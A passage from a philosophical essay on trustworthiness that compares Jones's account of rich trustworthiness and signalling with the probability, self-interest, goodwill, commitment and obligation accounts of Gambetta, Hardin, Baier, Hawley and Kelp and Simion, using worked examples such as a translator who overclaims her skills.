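| Business letters | Yes | That he can: she shows him samples | He sends her his letters and is happy with them |
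| Contracts | No: she doesn't know the legal vocabulary | That he can: her website offers "all documents" | He misunderstands a clause and pays to return a damaged shipment |
| Weekend rush jobs | No: she has the skill, but drops the work if friends ring | That he can: she tells him "any time" | His bid for a supermarket order arrives late |
| Interpreting on the telephone | Yes: she grew up speaking both languages | Nothing: she never mentions it | He pays someone else to sit in on his calls |
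| Keeping his prices secret | Yes | That he can't: she tells funny stories about old clients' spelling | He deletes the prices before sending her anything, then puts one back wrongly |
| Sworn translations for courts | No | That he can't: she tells him she isn't qualified | He goes to someone who is |

Ines overclaims twice, for different reasons. She lacks competence with contracts. She is competent at the weekend work but doesn't give Paul's reliance enough weight, so there she lacks the other half of basic trustworthiness. The results look much the same to Paul, who made plans based on what she signalled and lost money.

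He may also stop trusting her in domains where she deserves it. D'Cruz holds that being unable or unwilling to mark where one's trustworthiness ends is a distinctive kind of untrustworthiness. If you offer to do my wiring and I suspect that you don't know your own limits, I will be wary of letting you do my plumbing too, since your offer is no longer much evidence that you can do it. I will be warier still if I think you make such offers recklessly, and most of all if I think you make them because you don't care what happens to me. So when Paul discovers what went wrong with the contract, he may begin to wonder about the letters too, even though they are excellent, because the same person told him that both were fine.

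Her two underclaims do less harm, but they will probably last longer. An overclaim tends to come to light when someone acts on it and it fails, but nobody acts on an underclaim. Paul will go on paying his second interpreter for years without discovering that he needn't, and Ines will go on missing out on the fees. Her stories about spelling are worse than silence, because they lead him to conclude wrongly that she is indiscreet. She has never repeated anything that mattered, but he has no way to know that.

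Compare Ines with Rui, who has the same strengths and weaknesses. He is good at letters and telephone calls, discreet, poor at contracts and unreliable at weekends. He explains all this to Paul at their first meeting and gives him the number of a lawyer who reads Portuguese. Ines and Rui are equal in basic trustworthiness, since Paul can count on each of them for the same things. But Rui is much more richly trustworthy to him, and Paul would be better off hiring Rui even though he is no better a translator.

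Dora, a student, has a year of Portuguese. She can manage hotel bookings and simple emails, and she tells Paul that is all she can do. He won't lose a shipment by believing her. She meets both of Jones's conditions for rich trustworthiness, whereas Ines, who could do far more for him, doesn't properly meet the first. Dora is trustworthy in very little, but "richly" describes how well Paul can find what trustworthiness there is. Alfano and Huijts add a measure that takes account of quantity, which they call global rich trustworthiness. It is a matter of degree and depends on how many people someone is trustworthy towards, in which domains, and how compelling she finds their reliance. Dora would score badly on the range of domains.

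### When nobody believes the signal

Ines could fix her own signals with a better website and fewer stories. Other people signal accurately and nobody believes them.

D'Cruz (2017), in *Reasons to Renounce Distrust*, describes an incident on a Delta flight from Detroit to Minneapolis in October 2016. A man lost consciousness, and Dr Cross, a physician sitting two rows away, offered to help. A flight attendant told her to put her hand down because they were looking for "actual physicians", which delayed the man's care. Cross is a Black woman, and according to the *Washington Post* story that D'Cruz quotes, the attendant didn't believe that a Black woman was a doctor.

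Cross had the competence, knew she had it, was willing to use it, and signalled it the way aeroplane passengers normally do. Did she still fall short of rich trustworthiness towards the attendant?

Jones's draft considers who is to blame when people fail to trust a trustworthy person. Sometimes stereotypes and prejudice have frightened them off. The fault is then theirs, and their failure to recognise her trustworthiness is itself a form of disrespect. At other times the trustworthy person is at fault, because she could have shown others what they could count on her for and didn't. Cross's case is clearly of the first kind and Ines's of the second.

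This still leaves open whether Cross meets the definition, which requires B to be able to signal reliably *to A*. If that means getting A to draw the right conclusion, Cross couldn't do it, and she was not richly trustworthy to the attendant. Someone could defend this reading by arguing that we want rich trustworthiness so that people can find help, and a signal that the attendant dismissed didn't help the unconscious man. The reading needn't insult Cross either, just as it doesn't insult a speaker to say that a deaf man can't hear her.

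But on this reading, the attendant's prejudice would make Cross less richly trustworthy just by stopping the attendant from believing her. It seems better to say that B can signal reliably to A if she can give A evidence from which A could reach the right conclusion by weighing it fairly. Miranda Fricker's work on testimonial injustice provides a standard for weighing evidence fairly. McGlynn (2023), in *Making life more interesting*, explains that Fricker asks hearers to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that she is telling the truth. When prejudice makes them give her less, they do her an injustice. In one of Fricker's examples, from *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood has good reasons to suspect Ripley over her fiancé's disappearance, but her fiancé's father dismisses her suspicions as "woman's intuition".

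This second reading faces a difficulty because knowing one's audience is part of the ability to signal, so B can't just address an ideal listener. If Paul doesn't know what a sworn translation is, Ines should explain it to him, not complain that a better-informed client would have understood. B could reasonably be expected to allow for A's ignorance and unfamiliar customs but not for A's prejudice, though in practice people often can't tell which they are facing. Jones's published wording doesn't settle which reading is right, but her remarks about fault fit the second one better.

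### Trying harder to signal

Jones includes the ability to override standing channels among the skills of a richly trustworthy person, and people like Cross can sometimes use it to get past prejudice. Saint-Croix cites research in which Black employees who adapted their speech and manner at work struck their colleagues as professional. But trying to signal more strongly is risky, and the risk is greatest for the people who most need to do it.

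In one of Saint-Croix's examples, Reina is the only woman in a programming class and spots a mistake in the professor's algorithm. If she points it out, the others may ignore her because she is a woman. If she lowers her voice and adds technical jargon to make them listen, they may notice that she is putting on an act and think less of her than before. A prejudiced audience is likely to be watching for this, and if she gets a term wrong, she will seem to confirm what they already believed. Saint-Croix also points to studies of hiring in which employers marked candidates down when they noticed them trying to make an impression, and noticed honest attempts more often than deceptive ones. This may not hold outside job interviews, but if it does, people who have something true to signal are at a disadvantage against people who are making it up.

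D'Cruz describes a shopper who zips up her bags and keeps her hands in view so that staff won't suspect her of stealing. This can easily backfire, because we tend to expect trustworthy people to be unselfconscious, and confidence tricksters also work hard to seem honest. She could challenge the staff directly, but they can deny that they distrusted her, and may believe their own denial. She might do better to act as though they already trusted her, in the hope of putting them at ease, though this takes patience and a little pretence. D'Cruz doesn't present any of these approaches as a solution.

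In her 2013 chapter on distrusting the trustworthy, Jones explains why a good signal may achieve so little. As D'Cruz reports it, she thinks that distrust affects how we interpret evidence. Her main example is how often police in the United States stop young Black men: "By doing nothing at all they are taken to be signaling untrustworthiness." She adds that distrust can survive a change of belief. A signal can do no more than convince us that someone is trustworthy, and we can sincerely accept that he is and still be too anxious to rely on him.

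All this makes Jones's division of fault harder to apply over time. A doctor whom cabin crew have turned away twice may not raise her hand the third time. Taken alone, that looks like a trustworthy person failing to signal, which Jones would count as the doctor's own fault. But she has stopped signalling because other people wouldn't listen. Katherine Hawley, whose work McGlynn discusses, argues that the obstacles to being trustworthy, and to keeping a reputation for it, are unequally distributed and often fall on people who are already disadvantaged. Before blaming someone for not signalling, it is worth asking how others responded when she did.

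Prejudice can damage basic trustworthiness too. D'Cruz points out that people who feel they can do nothing to earn trust have less reason to try, and get fewer chances to think of themselves as trustworthy. So unjustified distrust may eventually cause some of the behaviour that would have justified it.

### What the distrustful can do

If the fault often lies with those who distrust, they ought to be able to do something about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two closely related proposals, Naomi Scheman's "corrective trust" and D'Cruz's "humble trust". On both proposals, people should doubt their own distrust when it lines up with an oppressive stereotype, and work to correct the stereotype's influence on them. Even if the flight attendant felt sure that Cross wasn't a doctor, humble trust would have required her to ask where that certainty came from.

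D'Cruz treats renouncing distrust as something we do, because we can't stop feeling suspicious just by deciding to. He thinks that to distrust someone is to refuse to entrust them with anything we value, so to renounce distrust is to entrust them with something, even if we are still nervous. This gives them a chance to show that they are trustworthy, and seeing them do so can gradually remove our suspicion. It closely resembles the therapeutic trust of parents who lend a teenager the car, except that the parents are trying to improve the teenager, while D'Cruz's truster is mainly trying to correct herself.

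The humble person doesn't always bear the risk. D'Cruz raises this worry about Gandhi's view that brave people should trust even those they suspect of being their enemies. He asks what right we have to be brave on behalf of others in a more precarious position. On the aeroplane, the unconscious passenger had the most to lose. An attendant can't let just anyone treat a sick passenger, but she can ask every volunteer the same quick question about their training. Asking only the Black woman, however politely, would repeat the original mistake.

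Alfano and Huijts approach the truster's side differently, with a counterpart to Jones's idea that they call rich trustingness. A is richly trusting towards B if there are domains in which A is willing to count on B to respond to A's reliance, and A is willing and able to signal those domains reliably to B. Such signals matter because trustworthy people also need to find people willing to trust them. Alfano and Huijts give the example of an entrepreneur who needs money for a new business. Some investors may be willing to trust her with their money, but unless they let her know, she will waste months on people who were never going to invest.

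A person can become known as trusting by building a record of trusting particular sorts of people with particular things. She can start by taking small risks on people she has no strong reason to trust. Each risk helps establish her reputation and gives her information about the other person. Alfano and Huijts recommend this only to those with enough money and resilience to survive being let down.

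Alfano and Huijts's definition of rich trustingness includes some people whom they presumably wouldn't want to praise. An investor who announces that he will back anybody, and does, meets both conditions, but swindlers will soon seek him out. Elsewhere Alfano and Huijts describe a trusting person as someone disposed to trust when trust is warranted, and the definition of rich trustingness needs a similar condition. It also leaves out how well A reads the signals that come back from others. The flight attendant was openly willing to count on a doctor, but she didn't recognize the one two rows away with her hand up.

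Small tests help with honest mistakes. Suppose Paul tells Ines that he would gladly give her more work if he knew what else she could do, and asks her to sit in on one unimportant call with an olive grower. He risks ten awkward minutes. If she is as good as she ought to be, he will learn this without her having to find the right way to tell him, and he can stop paying his other interpreter.

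## Rival accounts: probability, self-interest and goodwill

On Jones's account, Paul, the olive oil importer, ought to care why Ines translates his letters well, because she is trustworthy to him only if she treats his counting on her as a reason to do it. Paul might say that he doesn't care why she translates them well, so long as she does. She may be afraid of losing clients, proud of her Portuguese or fond of Paul, and the letters will read the same. Some writers agree with Paul, and others think the motive matters but choose a different one from Jones.

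### Any motive that gets the job done

The sociologist Diego Gambetta sides with Paul. In a passage that Jones quotes in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, he defines trust as "a certain level of subjective probability", meaning how likely the truster thinks another person is to do something that her own choices depend on and that she can't check beforehand. To call someone trustworthy is to say that he is likely enough to do us good, or at least no harm, for us to consider cooperating with him.

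Bauer (2014), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, separates trustworthiness from its causes. This suits people who want to measure trustworthiness, because a researcher who leaves wallets in the street can count how many come back but can't see why anyone returned one. It also lets researchers test whether people with goodwill are more trustworthy than people without it, which they couldn't do if goodwill were part of the definition.

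The definition also fits a common way of thinking in economics. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, describes a theory in which people assign probabilities to others' actions, as they would to any future event, and try to keep down the cost of gathering information. In *Trustworthy by Convention*, Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues, including Gambetta, (2012) studied a game with several trusted parties, each of whom may have an incentive to do whatever the others do. A player may do what he is trusted to do merely because he expects the others to, and that is enough under Gambetta's definition.

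Jones objects that the probability account is too broad. Fear, habit, vanity, virtue, self-interest and goodwill can all make someone likely to act, so when we learn that a person is trustworthy about some action, we can conclude only that he is likely to do it. There also can't be a theory of how to make more people trustworthy, since trustworthy people have nothing in common that we could encourage. Jones adds that the account leaves out the truster and describes only a relation between a person and an action.

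That last complaint seems overstated. Gambetta's definition does mention the truster, because the action has to be good for us and likely enough for us to consider cooperating, although the trusted party doesn't have to take any notice of us. If anything, the definition makes trustworthiness depend too much on the truster. A hitchhiker in a snowstorm will consider getting into a car that she would have turned down in good weather. Taken literally, the definition implies that the driver became trustworthy when the snow started, even though his intentions haven't changed.

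The claim that the category explains nothing is also doubtful. Banks sort borrowers by how likely they are to repay, without asking whether they are honourable or just afraid of bailiffs, and this sorting helps to explain who gets a mortgage. Jones accepts that estimates of probability give us a usable concept of *trust*, but thinks the matching concept of trustworthiness has no explanatory use. Yet if people's estimates explain why they start cooperating, the accuracy of those estimates should help to explain whether they continue.

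Jones's point about encouragement is stronger. Suppose a clinic wants its dentists to be more careful. If they are careful because they fear the inspector, more inspections may help, but a dentist who is careful out of pride may only feel insulted. The manager has to know which motive she is dealing with, and Gambetta's use of "trustworthy" doesn't distinguish between them. He could reply that finding the causes is a separate job, to do after the measuring. That is reasonable, but it limits the measurement's usefulness. A record of careful work is a fair guide to future work under similar conditions, but once conditions change, whether the dentist stays careful depends on the motive.

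### A stake in keeping the relationship going

Russell Hardin does name a motive. In his definition, quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, I trust you because I think you stand to gain by giving my interests proper weight in the matter at hand. You stand to gain because "you value the continuation of our relationship". Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, since my interests become part of yours.

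The encapsulation is only partial, because you need to look after only the interests I am counting on you to look after. Meddling in my other interests is more likely to end the relationship than to save it. A regular customer can trust her greengrocer about the tomatoes even if neither feels any warmth toward the other, and she would be annoyed if he took an interest in her marriage.

An advantage of Hardin's account is that people can often get the evidence it requires. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, Hardin (1992) argues that we must decide whom to trust using whatever knowledge we have, and that long, close relationships are only one source of it. It is often easier to work out what a stranger stands to gain than what he feels about us.

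His best-known illustration comes from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in the chapter *The Confession of a Passionate Heart*. A lieutenant colonel in charge of army funds lends them between inspections to a merchant named Trifonov, who trades with the money at a fair, then returns it with interest and a present. The arrangement suits them both until the army replaces the colonel. When the colonel asks for the money back, Trifonov says he never received any. The colonel can hardly complain to the authorities, because he wasn't allowed to lend it.

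Hardin's account easily explains this. While the colonel kept his post, Trifonov could expect another loan, so it was in his interest to repay the last one. Once the posting ended, Trifonov could expect no more loans and had no more reason to be honest. Hardin's account might have served the colonel better than a theory that had him look for a good heart, because it implies that he should have stopped trusting Trifonov before making a loan that might still be outstanding when he left.

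Jones uses the same story against Hardin. In the draft she argues that Trifonov never treated the colonel's reliance as a reason. He kept track of what the colonel expected only because meeting those expectations was a sign of where the profit lay, and in his eyes only the profit justified repaying the money. He never made the colonel's interests his own, though for a while he had grounds to act as if he had.

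Hardin and Jones agree about everything Trifonov did, so the story alone can't settle their dispute. Hardin could say without absurdity that Trifonov was trustworthy and then stopped being so, just as a friend who falls out with you and stops helping you may still have been trustworthy before. But the timing of the change counts against Hardin, because the colonel has most to lose just when he has nothing left to offer. Many people end up in that position, since they tend to need others when they are ill, broke or leaving town. Hardin is right that many useful relationships fail at that point, but someone who wanted a trustworthy person would be hoping for a relationship that lasts through such times.

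The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection to Hardin's definition. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around while he daydreams about having sex with them. The women don't know this. He seems to meet Hardin's definition, since he values the relationship and takes enough of their interests into account to preserve it. But the women wouldn't call him trustworthy if they found out why he employs them.

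Hardin might answer that the women count on their employer for wages and decent hours, and that he is trustworthy about those and untrustworthy about their dignity. But the objection concerns *why* he pays the wages, so narrowing the domain to wages doesn't answer it. If he loses interest in one of the women, he no longer has the same reason to consider her, and she may never learn why her shifts have got worse.

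Some critics go further and deny that Hardin is describing trust. Lawrence Becker argued that trust based on such calculation is indistinguishable from knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume that Hardin edited, replies that Becker oversimplifies considerably. The colonel's case partly supports this reply, because he had no way of forcing Trifonov to pay and didn't know that Trifonov would.

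Philip Pettit appeals to a more sociable kind of self-interest, the desire for esteem. Most of us want others to think well of us. If you openly trust someone, you show that you think well of her, and she risks losing your good opinion if she lets you down. So trust may motivate even people with no special virtue to be reliable. Pettit calls this "the cunning of trust".

Jones replies in a note that the love of esteem ties people only loosely to what others are counting on them to do. A dentist who wants her patients' admiration will do beautiful work on the front teeth but may rush a back molar that nobody will see. Jones does give esteem an indirect role. We tend to like people who seem to like us, liking them makes us amiable, and an amiable person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act. But her amiability quickly fades if she comes to think the other person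 is exploiting it.

### Goodwill, and why Jones gave it up

For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her view implies that you aren't trusting someone when you rely on him to behave selfishly, even if you are quite sure that he will. The colonel relied on Trifonov's greed, so unless he also believed that the merchant wished him well, he didn't trust Trifonov, and Trifonov could not have betrayed his trust.

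Trust often comes mixed with other kinds of reliance. Baier's shopkeeper takes precautions against poisoners partly because poisoned customers are bad for profits. His customers can rely on that motive, and they can also trust him to want them to come to no harm, at least as long as this doesn't cost him much. The goodwill can be slight, as when we trust strangers in lonely library stacks to be looking for books, or enemies not to shoot when we put out a white flag. Baier's first attempt at a definition allows for this by describing trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill.

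A goodwill account explains why a failure can hurt as well as inconvenience us, since it may reveal that someone doesn't care about us as we thought. But Baier doesn't think goodwill is enough. She imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. The babysitter means well but acts in an untrustworthy way, because the parents didn't leave the decoration of the house to her.

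In other cases, goodwill isn't enough. Holton points out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Cogley answers that trusting someone involves believing that she owes you goodwill, which the trickster doesn't believe about his victim. This repairs the account of trust but leaves "goodwill" undefined, the difficulty that led Jones to abandon her own goodwill account.

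If goodwill means friendly feeling, the account excludes too many people, because you can trust a doctor who is not your friend and has no wish to be. *Demoralising Trust*, which borrows the point from McLeod, adds that kindness can get in the way, since a doctor who hates to upset her patients may be slow to tell them how ill they are.

Jones had tried to avoid this in 1996 by using "goodwill" broadly. Goodwill could come from liking someone or from being generally benevolent, honest or conscientious. By 2012 she had decided that this breadth made it a "meaningless catchall that merely reports the presence of some positive motive". The motive might not even concern the truster. An honest witness may tell the truth for its own sake, with no thought for the defendant whose freedom depends on it.

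In the draft, Jones doubts that an account of trustworthiness can require only the absence of ill will, unless somebody can explain what ill will is. She writes that on a particularly trying morning she may snarl at the whole world and still come through for some of the people counting on her, "even if not with a smile".

McLeod also found goodwill too vague and replaced it with moral integrity, which means doing what one thinks is right. Because people can do dreadful things that they think are right, she added that the truster must expect the other person's moral outlook to be similar enough to her own. This is more definite than goodwill, but it is hard to see why a patient needs to know anything about her dentist's moral outlook beyond how he treats patients.

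A defender of Baier could try to save the goodwill account by requiring only minimal goodwill. Jones already allows for this, but says it is a mistake to think of it as something over and above responding to the other person's reliance. The two accounts then look very close, but they still differ over a friend who adores you and has left you waiting outside the cinema five times this year. He has plenty of goodwill in the ordinary sense. Jones can say that his fault is giving too little weight to the fact that you are waiting, whereas Baier would have to say that his goodwill doesn't extend to punctuality, which is an odd way to describe goodwill.

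### Taking away the threat or the profit

In the draft, Jones proposes that benevolence, conscientiousness and the rest belong together because each can be a reason-enabling condition for the thought "he's counting on me". To show how people can accept the same reason on different grounds, she adapts an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which a college admissions committee agrees to count family ties in an applicant's favour. One member agrees because alumni give money, another because she thinks the college has implicitly promised it, and a third because the committee can't deliberate together unless its members agree on what counts.

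The background state helps explain the reason but doesn't replace it. A compassionate woman helps her neighbour because he needs help. Her compassion explains why his need moves her, but her reason isn't "I am compassionate". If it were, she would be thinking about her own character when she should be thinking about him.

Jones thinks someone who acts only from fear isn't responding to another person's reliance. Suppose Paul threatens to ruin Ines's reputation if she ever misses a deadline. She will now track his expectations very carefully, and she may be extremely punctual. Jones would test her motive by imagining that Ines is still afraid of Paul but knows he can't retaliate on this one occasion. If she then lets the deadline pass without a thought, his reliance was never her reason for meeting deadlines. She only used it to work out what she had to do to avoid punishment. Jones allows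 for mixed cases, such as a man who responds to the expectations of a stern father whom he also reveres.

The test for self-interest is whether someone remains reliable once the profit is gone, and Trifonov failed it when the colonel's posting ended. But not everyone who starts from self-interest would fail. A shopkeeper might be honest at first because it is profitable, then find after thirty years that she can't bear to leave a customer stranded, even in the week she closes the shop for good. Self-interest explains how she came to be like this, but she no longer acts on it. By Jones's test she is trustworthy, and Hardin could fairly claim that repeated dealings helped to make her so.

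Friendship may not always pass the test. Suppose you are too ill to be good company and too confused to thank a friend, so he no longer gets anything out of the friendship. Some friends would keep visiting and others would drift off. Jones would say that those who drifted off were not *good* friends, because responding to someone's reliance is part of being a good friend. That is plausible, but it means that good friendship passes the test partly by definition, an advantage self-interest doesn't have. How many actual friendships would pass is an empirical question.

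A further problem is that the fact that Trifonov stopped paying the money back can't by itself show that he lacked the right kind of reason. Jones accepts amiability as a state that makes reliance a reason, but she also says that it fades when we feel exploited. So an amiable person, like Trifonov, will stop responding when circumstances change in certain ways. To tell them apart, we also have to know what Trifonov was thinking while he was still paying, and the colonel had very little evidence of that.

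The hardest case for Jones may be a friend who cares deeply about your welfare. She usually does what you count on her to do because you would otherwise suffer. But when you count on her to lend you money for a bet, she thinks you would be better off without it, and your counting on her doesn't move her at all. Your reliance seems only ever to have been a sign of what would be good for you, much as Paul's deadlines were a sign of what would keep Ines safe. The babysitter with the purple paint has the same fault, since she acts on her own idea of what is good for the family instead of what the parents are counting on her to do.

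Jones has a partial answer. By her definition, if you count on someone, you will be worse off if they fail, so a person who cares about your welfare will usually have to care about what you are counting on. She also uses "he's counting on me" as shorthand for many thoughts, including "I'd be letting him down". A friend who refuses the loan but feels she owes you an explanation has given your reliance some weight. If she feels nothing of the kind, she isn't trustworthy to you about money, even if she loves you dearly.

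Conscientiousness raises a similar doubt. A conscientious doctor will treat an unconscious stranger who isn't counting on her, because it is her job. When the next patient is awake, anxious and counting on her, she may do the same things for the same reason. Jones can say that this patient's reliance also motivates the doctor, and in many doctors it probably does. But few patients would call a doctor untrustworthy if she were motivated only by the thought that this was her job.

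## Rival accounts: commitment and obligation

Katherine Hawley held that being trustworthy means living up to one's commitments, so a doctor who thinks only of doing her job is still trustworthy if she does it properly. Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion would also call the doctor trustworthy, because they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Neither account requires her to care that anyone is counting on her. The dispute with Jones is still open, and Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, lists it among the questions that divide philosophers of trust.

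### Commitments and cooked dinners

Hawley set out her account in "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014). She argues that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to doing it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. To be trustworthy in some respect, "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

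She uses "commitment" very broadly. People can take on commitments by promising, accepting a job, or going along with a convention. A commitment can be trivial, and the person who has it may not want it.

Hawley arrived at this view by asking what distrust is, a question she thought other philosophers had neglected. In an example that D'Cruz repeats, she isn't relying on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be offensive to say that she distrusts them about it. If they did bring a bottle, she wouldn't owe them an apology for not having counted on it. Accounts based on motives have trouble with distrust too. *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant 2022) describes Hawley's example of an honourable opponent who campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes he wrongly thinks she has committed. She can't rely on him for help, and he hasn't made her interests his own, but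 he is completely honest and she has no reason to distrust him.

Her example of a cooked dinner is more awkward for Jones. Suppose Hawley's partner relies on her to make dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person rather than an appliance, and he may be grateful. But he knows she would hate him to treat dinner as a matter of trust. If she doesn't cook one evening, he will be hungry, but he would be wrong to feel betrayed.

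Here he does rely on her, and both of them may know it, so we can't explain the lack of betrayal as we did with Kant's neighbours, by saying that the person relied on had no idea. Hawley's explanation is that she never committed to cooking. This seems right, because adding a commitment changes our reaction. If she had said that morning, "I'll do dinner, you get on with your work," he could reasonably feel let down when he found that she hadn't cooked.

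### Promising too much

In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley (2019) describes trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, both by keeping the commitments you have and by being careful about taking on new ones. People who mean well but agree to everything become untrustworthy because they take on more commitments than they can keep, or some that are too difficult for them.

Hawley's idea of commitment explains some of what Jones uses the idea of signalling to explain. When Ines's website offers contract translations that she can't manage, she has two faults on Jones's account, a lack of basic trustworthiness about contracts and a misleading signal. Hawley can explain both with the single idea that Ines has made commitments she isn't competent to meet. The website's wording might even be a broken promise in itself, because Hawley thinks that to assert something is to promise to speak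 truthfully and, in the same act, to keep or break that promise.

Hawley's account deals less fully with people who claim too little. Ines breaks no commitment by never telling Paul that she can interpret on the telephone, so on Hawley's account she is still trustworthy, whereas on Jones's she has failed to show him something he could count on her for. Hawley accepts that trustworthiness, considered narrowly, usually leads us to avoid new commitments, and that this has drawbacks for us and the people around us. It can even make us ungenerous. But she regards these as drawbacks of being trustworthy, while Jones would regard some of them as ways of being less than richly trustworthy.

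Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that on Hawley's view one could be trustworthy by making no commitments. Their example is a machine, but the objection also applies to people. Suppose one babysitter turns down every family that asks her, and another accepts most of them and arrives late twice a year. The first has broken no babysitting commitments, but it would be odd to call her the more trustworthy babysitter.

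Hawley considers a related worry about people who didn't take on commitments they ought to have. She answers that some roles and relationships commit us to taking on further commitments. A father can't stay trustworthy to his children by avoiding promises to them. This seems right about fathers, but it doesn't cover the babysitter, who has no relationship with the families she turns down. Jones avoids the difficulty by requiring the richly trustworthy to respond to the other person's dependency in at least some domains.

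### A disposition to fulfil obligations

In *What is trustworthiness?*, Kelp and Simion (2023) hold that you are maximally trustworthy about an action if you have the strongest possible disposition to fulfil your obligations to do it. Nobody meets this ideal, so Kelp and Simion measure a person's trustworthiness by how close that person comes to it. The strength of the disposition depends on how likely you are, in suitable conditions, to do the action when you are obliged to.

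Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, illustrate this with an example about washing dishes. George generally does the dishes when it is his turn, but not during the Eurovision final or when he is about to finish a book. Ann also skips them for Eurovision, but she will put down a book she has nearly finished, so she is more trustworthy about the dishes than George. Whether either of them is trustworthy *enough* to be called "trustworthy" depends on the conversation. We expect more of restaurant dishwashers than of teenagers doing the dishes at home, so the habits that make Ann a trustworthy teenager could make her an untrustworthy employee.

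When we call somebody trustworthy in general, or a trustworthy babysitter, we are saying that she passes the threshold for a range of actions. The context settles which actions matter and how strong the disposition must be. A doctor's patients and her hospital's managers may have different parts of her job in mind when they call her trustworthy.

Jones expects people to disagree about who is trustworthy. Kelp and Simion can explain part of this disagreement, because two people may be using different thresholds for calling someone trustworthy. But their definition doesn't mention the person who trusts. A dentist who takes care with private patients and rushes the others is trustworthy to some people and not to others, as Jones's definition directly implies. Kelp and Simion can get the same result only by giving the dentist a separate obligation to each patient. It is easy to identify such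 obligations for dentists, but harder when people depend on us and we owe them nothing in particular.

The obligations needn't be moral. Simion and Willard-Kyle allow that a professional thief can be maximally trustworthy about fulfilling his contracts to steal. So the account can allow for trustworthy accomplices, as Jones also wants to do.

Obligations and commitments usually coincide, but Hawley describes a case of obligation without commitment. Two armed strangers meet in a desert in the Wild West. Everybody knows that the truce in town doesn't extend to the desert, and nobody there has committed to sparing anyone. Hawley thinks that if one stranger shoots the other, he shows many vices, but not untrustworthiness. He still had an obligation not to kill, so Kelp and Simion's account seems to imply that he was untrustworthy.

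Tallant holds that trust involves believing that someone *ought* to do a thing and would do it if called on. On this view, the victim might still have trusted the killer. The victim might have believed that travellers shouldn't shoot each other, whether or not it was wise to expect them not to. This is a fair point about trust, but it doesn't address Hawley's additional claim about the killer's character.

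Hawley's verdict seems right if the strangers shoot on sight. But if one of them slowly puts his gun on the ground, he is counting on the other not to shoot, and the other can see it. Shooting him then seems treacherous as well as murderous, though the killer has promised nothing and had no time to object. Jones can explain the difference, because the victim has started to count on a response. The obligation not to shoot can't explain it, because the killer had that obligation all along, and Hawley would have to say that a man who only stood and watched had made a commitment.

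### Where the accounts disagree

Three cases show the differences: Hawley's dinner, Ines and her deadlines from the discussion of fear above, and Hawley's lift home. In the last, your daughter's friend has promised her a lift home from a party. You rely on the promise and drink several glasses of wine, so you can't fetch your daughter yourself. We can make this a case of unknown reliance by adding that the friend has no idea you are relying on her.

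| Case | Jones | Hawley | Kelp and Simion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's partner relies on a dinner she never undertook to cook | She is trustworthy about dinner only if she would treat his reliance as a compelling reason | She is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy about dinner | The question arises only if she has an obligation to cook |
| Ines meets every deadline, but only because Paul has threatened her | She is not trustworthy to Paul about deadlines | She is trustworthy about deadlines | She is trustworthy if her disposition to meet them is strong enough |
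| The friend drives your daughter home without knowing that you rely on it | She may be trustworthy to you, but she isn't responding to you | She is trustworthy about the lift | She is trustworthy if she is disposed to fulfil her obligation |

Ines's deadlines are the case that best supports Jones. Hinchman thinks someone can betray your trust while doing the right thing, if she does it only under coercion or if she has forgotten your trust and would have refused had she remembered it. Hawley has to call such people trustworthy as long as they had a commitment and kept it. If Paul withdraws his threat and Ines misses the next deadline, Hawley can say that Ines has now become untrustworthy, much as Hardin could say of Trifonov. That may accurately describe what Ines did, but it would have been a poor guide for Paul in deciding whether to withdraw the threat.

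Kelp and Simion are better placed, because they require a disposition. In an example from Simion and Willard-Kyle, George agrees to look after a dog and manages it only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure he does. Simion and Willard-Kyle say that George isn't trustworthy about looking after the dog. Kelp and Simion can say the same of Ines, and so agree with Jones without mentioning motives, if they don't count Paul's threat as part of the suitable conditions in which she has to be likely to act. If a permanent threat does count, they have to agree with Hawley.

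The lift home looks like the best case for Hawley. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories like Jones's imply that people must be aware that someone is counting on them in order to be trustworthy, since they couldn't respond to it otherwise. Baier thought we often trust people without their knowing it. We trust drivers we have never met to stop at red lights, and Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that we are entitled to, without any evidence about the particular driver, because a rule requires drivers to stop. If Baier is right, accounts that require awareness leave out much of ordinary trust.

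This objection may go too far, because Jones defines trustworthiness as a disposition. The retired nurse is trustworthy to neighbours who have never called on her, and the friend can be trustworthy to you if she would treat your reliance as a compelling reason once she knew about it. But Jones can't say that the friend shows this disposition by driving your daughter home, because the friend is doing it for your daughter.

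Suppose your daughter's friend has promised her a lift home, but your daughter decides to stay the night and releases her friend from the promise. The friend then has no commitment left, so on Hawley's account nobody's trustworthiness is in question when the friend drives home alone. Meanwhile, you are waiting up, wondering where your daughter is. If the friend knew you were waiting, you would hope that she would at least ring, and Jones's account, unlike Hawley's, explains that hope.

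### The sailor and the financier

The best-known counterexample to Hawley is a true story that Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, takes from Judith Herman's book on trauma. A navy veteran and other survivors of a sunken ship had been in the water for about twelve hours when a destroyer reached them. It first picked up the officers, who were already fairly safe in lifeboats. The veteran was clinging to a raft with seven or eight other enlisted men, and some of them drowned while they waited another six or seven hours to be rescued. Years later, he was most upset by how his own side had let him down.

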